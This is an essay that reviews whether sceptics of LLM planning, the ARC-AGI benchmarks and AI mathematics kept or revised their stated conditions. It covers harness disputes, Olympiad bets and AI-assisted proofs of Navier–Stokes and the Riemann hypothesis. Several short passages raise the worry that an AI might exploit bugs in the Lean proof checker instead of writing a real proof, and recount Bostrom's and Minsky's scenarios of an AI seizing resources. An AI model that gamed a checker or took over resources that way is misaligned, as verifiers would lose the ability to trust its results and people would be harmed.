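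Some of the plans were also very long. GPT-5 wrote a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps, while the models Apple tested had gone wrong within about 50 moves on a 255-move puzzle. The tasks differ, but both are long and repetitive, and the elevator plan shows that a later model could complete such a task without a mistake.

The language models needed far more computing power than the conventional planners. Each planner ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Anyone who already has a problem in formal notation would usually do better with a conventional planner.

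### Shortest plans and separate skills

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and they write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) studied the search for shortest plans in Blocksworld with only one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

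In their main problems, each block needed for the goal tower starts beneath other blocks in a separate tower. Removing each block on top takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block except the bottom one. If *d* is the total number of blocks to remove and *g* is the number of goal blocks, the shortest plan has 2*d* + 2(*g* − 1) actions. With two goal blocks, one under seven blocks and the other under three, the shortest plan has 20 + 2 = 22 actions.

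Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA failed beyond about 25. A planner that guarantees shortest plans finished none of the problems. But the planners had only 60 seconds. The formula also shows that it is enough to clear each goal block and then stack them in order. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, which makes the best order less obvious, the model solved about 58% of the problems but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its other valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. Even in the simpler version it found a shortest plan for only 21%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's phrase "near-perfect precision".

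The study gives better evidence about how the model works. The model wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem, as one would expect if it worked through the problem step by step rather than recalling whole plans. It also solved many of the problems when the researchers disguised the blocks as an abstract network of nodes and links.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. It tested eight skills that planning requires, such as listing every action possible in a given state. The larger reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 89% at predicting what an action changes and 80% at choosing a good next action, but no more than 66% on the other six. The paper appeared at a conference in 2026, and its abstract says that "current frontier" models have a long way to go, but the only reasoning models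 it tested were o1-preview and o1-mini, both from 2024. It is therefore no evidence against the planning ability of GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What Kambhampati changed and what he kept

Kambhampati's group openly revised its view of reasoning models within about a week of o1's release. In a September 2024 paper, the group called the improvement "quantum". It still described earlier LLMs as "approximate retrievers", but called o1 an "approximate reasoner" and placed it in a new category, large reasoning models. This allowed the group to keep its claim that LLMs can't plan by making an exception that Kambhampati had not mentioned before the result.

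The reason for treating o1 as an exception was partly wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was "fundamentally different" from an LLM in its architecture and operation. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues described reasoning models as "transformer-based large language models" with further training, and noted that DeepSeek-R1 uses no verifier when it answers. Their 2024 claim that LLMs cannot plan "by themselves" is therefore false as worded.

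But the models were trained differently, and the narrower claim has held up well. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025 without training it as a reasoning model, solved 20 of the 360 new problems and none with scrambled names.

Kambhampati had called for verifiers well before o1, so he did not add that part of his position to defend the rest. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) recommends using reasoning models as better "but still fallible" sources of plans for a verifier to check. That is still good advice, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. But the advice concerns when to trust a plan, and it doesn't show that models can't plan, since people's plans need checking too.

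He also wrote in 2023 that there was no basis for assuming LLMs could correct their own plans. That claim has held up less well. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports better results on Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld when a model criticises its own plans.

Kambhampati's explanation of why reasoning models succeed builds on his 2023 point about training. During reinforcement learning, a verifier checks the model's answers, and he and his colleagues describe this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model. That describes the training fairly, but it doesn't show that the trained model only retrieves. If "retrieval" includes applying a learned method to a new problem with meaningless names, then students who learn to plan are also retrieving.

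Since o1, Kambhampati's main argument has been about the reasoning that models write before they answer. His group examined small models trained to imitate the written steps of a search program. Many of the steps the models wrote broke the program's rules, even when the final answer was right. In another experiment by the group, people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its wrong answers. He therefore advises users to check the answer and ignore the reasoning. In July 2026 he gave a talk called *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* at a planning workshop.

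This criticism came after the results, but it does not invalidate them. Corrêa and colleagues scored only the plans, and a model can produce a valid plan even if its written reasoning poorly reflects how it found that plan.

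## What was passing the ARC puzzles supposed to show?

Kambhampati gave old planning problems new names so that models couldn't answer them from memory. In 2019, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had made a more ambitious test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), in which every puzzle was supposed to have its own rule.

Each ARC puzzle gives a few examples of small grids of coloured squares, with each input grid paired with its output grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new input and produce the whole output grid. In one puzzle that Willison reprints, the rule is to draw a line between the single blue squares and turn any rectangle it crosses blue. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which a child of four or five has.

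In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the test, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. A program that plays chess well after millions of games is highly skilled, but by this definition it may have little intelligence. An ARC score is therefore hard to interpret alone, because a child who solves a puzzle at first sight gets the same mark as a model trained on a million similar ones, even though the child has learned far more efficiently.

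### Chollet's answer in June 2024

In June 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which offered $500,000 to the first team to score 85%. Entries had to be open source and run offline on limited hardware. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether he would think LLMs were on track to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) if the biggest model a year later scored 80%.

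Chollet did not agree to that condition. He was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80% in a year", but did not rule it out. If it happened, he said, "you would also have to look at how this was achieved". In his view, a model trained on "millions or billions of puzzles similar to ARC" would still be using memorisation. He added that ARC was "not a perfect benchmark" and that someone might be able to hack it that way.

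Patel then asked what GPT-5 would have to do to change Chollet's mind about LLMs. Chollet said he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model given a task "truly novel from the perspective of its training data" could "actually adapt on the fly". He would then think LLMs were on the path to AGI, and he said the same of any other AI technique. Later in the conversation he said that a system that solved ARC without brute force would probably be "a huge milestone on the way to AGI", though not necessarily AGI itself.

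This is a real stated condition, but it doesn't specify a number for "critical mass" or who judges what is novel. It does specify the ability Chollet thought LLMs lacked, which was learning while answering. The best system at the time, by Jack Cole, scored 35%. Cole had trained a small model on millions of generated puzzles and then trained it a little more on each test puzzle's examples before it answered. Chollet said such a system scored 1% or 2% without that last step.

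Patel replied that people who believed in scaling expected this kind of adaptation to be a fairly simple addition to an LLM. Chollet disagreed: "It is everything." He thought the best approach would combine an LLM's knowledge with a deeper search for the program that solves each puzzle.

### o3 and the first pass

Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize set for its public leaderboard, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test set as 100 private puzzles. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% at the cheaper setting, which cost $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the larger run, but Willison estimated it at about $1.1 million for the public set.

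OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC's public training set, or about 300 of its 400 puzzles, far fewer than the millions in Chollet's objection. ARC Prize publishes the set for people to train on, and Chollet saw no sign that OpenAI had generated more puzzles. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

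Chollet had been wrong about the date, and he revised his view of what these systems could do. In statements that Willison collected, he credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, including the one with the blue line.

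Chollet kept his view of ordinary LLMs by suggesting that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by an LLM. This fits what he had told Patel about search, so he did not invent the distinction to explain away the result. But he admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked. Reasoning models are also LLMs with further training, as Kambhampati's group later acknowledged. Chollet was right that models needed to adapt during the test, but wrong about how hard it would be to make them do so.

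In January 2025 Chollet wrote that people didn't appreciate "how simple ARC-AGI-1 was". He thought failing it showed a near-total inability to adapt. A system that passed had "non-zero fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but the result revealed "rather little" about how close the system was to human intelligence.

Chollet's denial that o3 was AGI agrees with what he had said in June. The rest of his response is harder to reconcile with those earlier remarks. He had told Patel that ARC was "a kind of IQ test for machine intelligence" and meant partly as a measure of how close AI was to AGI. After o3, he treated it as a test of whether an ability was present at all. He had a good reason for the change, though he gave it only after the result. The model's best score was above the roughly 85% he gave for average people, yet it failed puzzles that people find obvious.

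### ARC-AGI-2

In the June 2024 interview, Chollet also said he wanted to "release an ARC 2.0 version later this year" because some puzzles in the first version were too alike and others might resemble things online. The best score on the first version was still 35% when he gave these reasons for replacing it.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, three months after o3's result. It uses the same kind of grids, but many of the puzzles require several interacting rules, or a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out. Tests on untrained people showed that humans could solve every puzzle. Chollet had said in December that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%.

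The second version of the puzzles remained difficult for AI systems for about a year. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. That December, the start-up Poetiq used GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the second version and 98.5% on the original.

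The contest took longer because its entries run offline on a small budget, $50 for 120 puzzles according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls it the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Knoop had said in 2024 that ARC would take years to solve. He was right about cheap, open systems, though the puzzles had become harder in the meantime.

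Chollet's warning to look at how a score was achieved applies here too. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Llama 3.1, which passed the Turing test, is more than 5,000 times larger. A specialised system can evidently solve a good share of the puzzles without anything like general intelligence, so Chen's result is better evidence about efficient methods for ARC than about AGI. GPT-6.2's score is stronger evidence about AGI because the same model can do many other things.

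### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as a test of agentic intelligence, meaning the ability to explore, work out a goal and act on it. At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things and see what changes.

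The score compares how many actions a system takes on each level with how many first-time human players took. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A person can therefore finish a game and still score well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

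At launch the best model scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI investigated and blamed the harness for the low score.

### Two settings and two scores

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what went wrong. After each move, ARC Prize's harness deleted Sol's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

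OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before. The 7.8% score came from a separate set of games that ARC Prize does not publish, so the increase can't be measured from it.

Chollet accepted much of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that are available to every customer and "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3", as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

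In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, with two setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The new "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $18,817. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

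Other models have shown similar gaps. The table combines scores from ARC Prize with the standard-harness scores that Faisal reports for the last three models.

| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
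| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two used different harnesses. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with OpenAI's reasoning effort setting at "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. But the article's title goes too far, because the score also rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, without the adapter.

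A judge could now rule either way on a March bet that no model would pass ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with the other. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it gives each the same interface, but the adapter better shows what models can do in use. The adapter also makes for a fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability of a "system" to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, the adapter's score should count, since customers can use the same memory features.

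When a harness is built for the games, its designers may have done part of the work that the test is supposed to measure. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that a custom harness had scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues told models to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. They reached 99% on the public games with models whose verified scores were far lower, partly by rerunning low-scoring games with a stronger model and keeping the better score.

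In August Nvidia announced a score of 100% with Claude Opus 5 and its own harness, which added lasting memory and a supervisor that intervened when the model got stuck in a loop. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet objected within hours that a perfect score on the public demonstration games was not a perfect score on the benchmark. He and Knoop had likewise attached a caveat to any result from public puzzles in 2024.

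ARC Prize found that Astra, in its written reasoning, turned each game's mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He also said that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but not proof of AGI, and that the key question was how robust the ability is.

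### Did the new versions move the goalposts?

Judging by the dates, the charge against Chollet is mostly wrong. He announced the plan for ARC-AGI-2 six months before o3 passed the first version. ARC Prize was already publishing lessons from a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, when no contest entry had come close to solving ARC-AGI-2. He also said before o3 that solving the first version would not necessarily amount to AGI. But he did change his position on one point after o3 passed, claiming that a pass is little evidence of how close a system is to human intelligence.

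ARC Prize changed the conditions of ARC-AGI-3 after models had failed it, by adding the provider adapter, which made the test easier for AI. OpenAI had produced evidence that scores from the old harness understated what its model could do. ARC Prize continued to publish the standard score, so anyone who prefers the original conditions can still use that score.

The succession of tests also follows from a condition Chollet gave in the ARC Prize post on o3. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Passing a single test can't meet this condition, and the test designers themselves would have to report that they had run out of ideas. But the first version lasted five years, the second about one, and the third less than six months if the adapter counts, so such gaps between humans and AI are getting harder to find,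 or at least quicker to close.

Chollet's other condition, which he gave Patel, looks nearly met. The unpublished games are new to the models, which work out the rules as they play and often need fewer moves than people do. Chollet said such adaptation would put an AI technique on the path to AGI. He also called LLMs "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI", which now looks wrong because the systems that adapt this well were developed from LLMs. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI would need new ideas, which can be true even if LLMs turn out to be part of how AGI is reached.

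ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will address an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. The earlier versions could show a gap between AI and people because untrained people could solve them. If most people can't do the new tasks either, a model's failure won't show that it lacks something ordinary humans have.

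## What did people say when AI proved the theorems they had named?

Whether a model passed ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness. Proofs avoid that dispute because mathematicians can check them without knowing what software helped produce them. People can still disagree about how much humans helped with a proof and what the result means.

### Olympiad gold by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a six-problem contest for the world's best school students. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, were looking for a question they disagreed on that time would settle. They chose whether an AI would be able to win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

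Christiano wrote in advance, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a sudden jump in what AI can do) from 30% to perhaps 50%, and would suspect that his error bars were too narrow in general. A silver or bronze would not lead him to make any of these changes.

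These numbers fit the rule that possible later beliefs, weighted by their likelihood, must average out to the starting one. If a gold medal, to which he gave an 8% chance, would raise his probability from 25% to 40%, four years without one would lower it only to about 23.7%.

The credit for winning was just as lopsided. Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did, so a gold medal would count two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit of evidence. No gold medal would count 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky did not give his own list of what he would believe if no AI won gold.

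In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its model took the exam in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

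The bet's wording could have caused a dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, said he had been forecasting an AI built before the contest. A system that first managed it in the autumn would have met only Yudkowsky's condition. The July results came within days of the exam, and Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve as yes. He did not post new figures for 2040 or for a hard takeoff in the discussion of the bet.

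Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that people could learn little about AI progress from the medals. Both models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Christiano had made the same point in 2022, before the medals. He warned that a machine could get gold in a year when the problems were easy, and said he would change his view less if it did so without solving the hardest one.

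Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, with a rule for deciding which problem was hardest. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, and in that case his rule picked problem 3, which the systems failed to solve. By 2025, no AI had solved the problem his rule picked in any of those years. Christiano therefore lost on gold but was right about the hardest problem. By his own account, losing on gold should have changed his mind somewhat less than if an AI had also solved the hardest problem.

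### Why Litt gave up his bet

Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu bet on whether AI could write papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030, a much higher bar than an Olympiad medal. Litt gave three-to-one odds, which implies a 25% chance that he would lose.

First Proof, a trial in February 2026, helped change Litt's mind. Eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas, small results needed for larger theorems, from their unreleased papers and gave anyone, including AI companies, a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and about six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct. Together, the attempts solved perhaps eight of the ten. "The performance was higher than I expected," Litt said, though he also complained of "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

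In the February statement that Marginal Revolution quotes, he said he now expected to lose and had misjudged even the models that already existed. He thought the error showed more in the tone of his comments than in their content, which had been cautious.

When he conceded in August, he explained to Be Giant where his reasoning had gone wrong. In 2025 the models already seemed to know everything, and a person with that much knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good mathematics. The models were not, so he inferred that they lacked other abilities. They then acquired some of those abilities more easily than he expected, and did not need others because their superhuman strengths compensated. He had assumed that a machine would need the same mixture of skills as a mathematician.

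Litt also said in August that the models' best work covered only a small part of mathematics. He had raised much the same doubt after agreeing to the bet but well before losing it, in an interview with Epoch AI some months after the 2025 Olympiad. The bet was meant to indicate whether models would be better than people at mathematical research, but he had come to think it "a very poor proxy". He pointed out that some mathematicians publish in the *Annals* every year without making the others redundant, because each has different methods. At the time of the interview, he put his chance of losing at about 25%, or a little more.

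In the same interview he made several forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them.

| Litt's forecast for the next ten years | What had happened about a year later |
|---|---|
| No AI will solve a Millennium problem autonomously | AI had solved two, with human contributions |
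| In total, none or one will fall | Two had fallen |
| 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | An AI had proved it, working with a mathematician |

The first forecast may still count as correct because it includes the word "autonomously", but that would be a weak defence because Litt did not expect AI to matter much here. He said at the time that the tasks AI could help with, or seemed likely to help with soon, were not the main obstacles to solving major conjectures.

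### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof that such a flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for the proof and that one of its models verified it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The case with no outside force remained open.

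People disagree about who deserves the credit. The proof builds on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on a rival solution, and Buckmaster's account of events differs from OpenAI's. This dispute affects any condition that requires an AI to work alone, but not one that requires only that the problem be solved with AI's help.

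### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson explains it to beginners by supposing that each whole number *x* has a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to one million. The actual number is 78,498, so the prediction is off by 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to any number *n* is never much larger than √*n*, which is 1,000 for a million.

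On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, along with a generalised version. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his letter describing the work. Alpöge had them combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, he credits Claude with choosing how many times to repeat a certain construction.

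Mathematicians had long known a proof of a related hypothesis about curves, in which simpler objects replace the whole numbers. Litt had told Epoch AI that a proof of the original hypothesis should look like the French mathematician André Weil's proof of the related one, if anyone could make Weil's steps work for whole numbers. Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of a different proof of the related hypothesis, by Sergei Stepanov. Litt's prediction of the method was therefore fairly close, though he was badly wrong about the date.

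The proof consists of some 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that much, so the judgement depends on computers, and here the criteria came first. On 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued the day after Alpöge's announcement, the proof passes all of them:

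- Does the code state the theorem correctly? It uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not word the theorem to suit his proof.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
- Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared them and found a match.
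- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) also found, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have allowed the proof to assume its conclusion.

Several checkers were used because any one of them might contain a mistake. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had found a number of bugs in Lean's core program that year, and that people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an AI do this without being asked. He wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

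Few conditions in the debate about AI have had such a clear ruling, though it covers only whether the theorem is true and the proof valid, not how much of the credit belongs to Claude. The proof also doesn't meet the terms of Litt's bet, because Alpöge guided the work and there is no paper to submit to the *Annals*. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

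### Had people named it as a warning sign?

Yudkowsky responded that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other challenge, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying it had been the most common choice for three decades. Yudkowsky gave no examples, and the earlier texts that mention the hypothesis mostly use it for something else.

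The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, summarises its scenario, in which someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Marvin Minsky is credited with an older version, in which the machine takes over the Earth's resources. In both stories, a harmless goal has a disastrous side effect. Neither is a claim that being able to prove the hypothesis would make an AI dangerous, and in Bostrom's story the disaster happens before any proof arrives.

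In other cases, people cite the hypothesis as an example of an extremely difficult problem. Litt told Epoch AI that his bet required an AI to produce good papers repeatedly, but added that if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, "probably we're past that". In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Aaronson recalls sceptics naming the Millennium problems as a group, which includes the Riemann hypothesis.

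There is good evidence that people had singled out the hypothesis as very hard, but little evidence that it was the most common warning sign of danger. To show that it was the most common, Yudkowsky would need a list of dated statements and a count of the alternatives.

His argument doesn't need the stronger claim, though. He also said that with earlier results, one could ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it. OpenAI had released 706 results at once in October, and anyone who picks the most impressive of them is partly selecting for problems that were easy for AI. Mathematicians had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long before any machine could attempt it, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to it.

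It is harder to say what the proof implies about danger. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company producing a huge quantity of partly enriched uranium, not yet fit for weapons. Williams suggests that the ability may not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, and that AI might solve the hardest problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. These views are more compatible than they look, because improving AI is mostly mathematics and programming, while nobody can quickly test a wedding plan.

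Calling the hypothesis a canary is also difficult to justify, because miners took a healthy canary as a reason to keep working. Yudkowsky had warned of extinction for many years while the hypothesis was unproved, and the lack of a proof does not seem to have reassured him much. By the same arithmetic as in Christiano's list, a proof can be strong evidence of danger only if people thought it unlikely or if its absence had reassured them. Yudkowsky must therefore have thought it unlikely. Forecasters thought an early proof unlikely too, since a week earlier they still expected one around 2035.

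### Aaronson's revision and Marcus's reservations

Scott Aaronson changed his mind after the Navier–Stokes result, two months before the Riemann proof. He recalls that around 2006, he and many colleagues dismissed fears of an AI takeover by saying there would be plenty of warning. AI agents would first escape containment and conspire to hack websites, and then AI would solve major mathematical problems, "even the Clay Millennium Problems". Only then would it be time to panic: "Wake me up when *that* happens!"

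In September 2026, Aaronson concluded that all this had come true. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He also described a "shell game" in which people say nobody ever denied AI could achieve its latest feat, and then name the next feat as the one that would really change their minds.

The condition specified a task and what to conclude once it was done, and Aaronson accepted that conclusion when he thought the task was done. But he reconstructed the condition from memory twenty years later. He quotes no text from 2006 and attributes the view to "many of us", so readers cannot check the wording or tell how seriously anyone meant it.

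His own test is whether the news, sent back twenty years, would have looked like the start of the singularity, a runaway acceleration of machine intelligence. He answers yes and adds, "No backsies." A general rule against taking back conditions is too strict. Hofstadter was right to give up his link between chess and general intelligence, because Deep Blue could only play chess. But people use Claude for all kinds of work, so a sceptic who wants to take back the 2006 condition needs a different reason.

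Gary Marcus called the Riemann proof amazing but stressed that a mathematician had guided the work and that it relied on Lean. He pointed to his 2024 prediction that AI would gain most in fields where a computer can verify the answers.

Alpöge's letter supports the point about guidance, at least for the early stages. The prediction predates the result and looks good so far. The point about Lean is weaker if Marcus means that language models cannot do serious mathematics without a symbolic program to check them, because OpenAI's Olympiad model had no tools. Checkable answers may still have helped developers train it, which is closer to what he predicted. Marcus's reservation is about which fields will progress fastest, and he had not said that a proof of a famous conjecture would change his view of language models. Yudkowsky, who draws a far more alarming conclusion, agrees with him that testable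 answers are important.

### Must a proof be understood?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must be something mathematicians can share and understand. Their main reason is that accepting 17 million lines of Lean means trusting the programs that checked them, whereas a mathematician can in principle go through an ordinary proof alone and see that the theorem is true.

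If this is a condition for calling something a proof, it matters when people first adopted it. The introduction to their article calls it "a radical new definition", and they write that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the gold standard. They suggest that the flood of AI-written proofs might lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal". So by their own account, the standard would change after machines had met the old one.

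Mathematicians never quite practised the old standard, however. Nesterov (2026) made this point in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, published in September, after Navier–Stokes but before the Riemann proof. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Mathematicians accepted the definition and boasted of the certainty it gave them. Nesterov calls this "merely a convenient lie", because as far as he knows, nobody has ever submitted an article with proofs written that way.

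Mathematicians valued understanding long before these AI proofs. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that mathematicians should be judged by how far they advance human understanding. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through far too many cases for a person to check. Thurston thought this proof caused controversy because people wanted to understand it, and that doubts about whether the theorem was true played little part.

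Around 2010 he put the same view more briefly in an online answer to a worried student: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." The mathematician David Bessis used this as the motto of an essay in April 2026, months before the Navier–Stokes result. So anyone who responds to the Riemann proof by saying that understanding matters more than theorems is repeating a long-held view.

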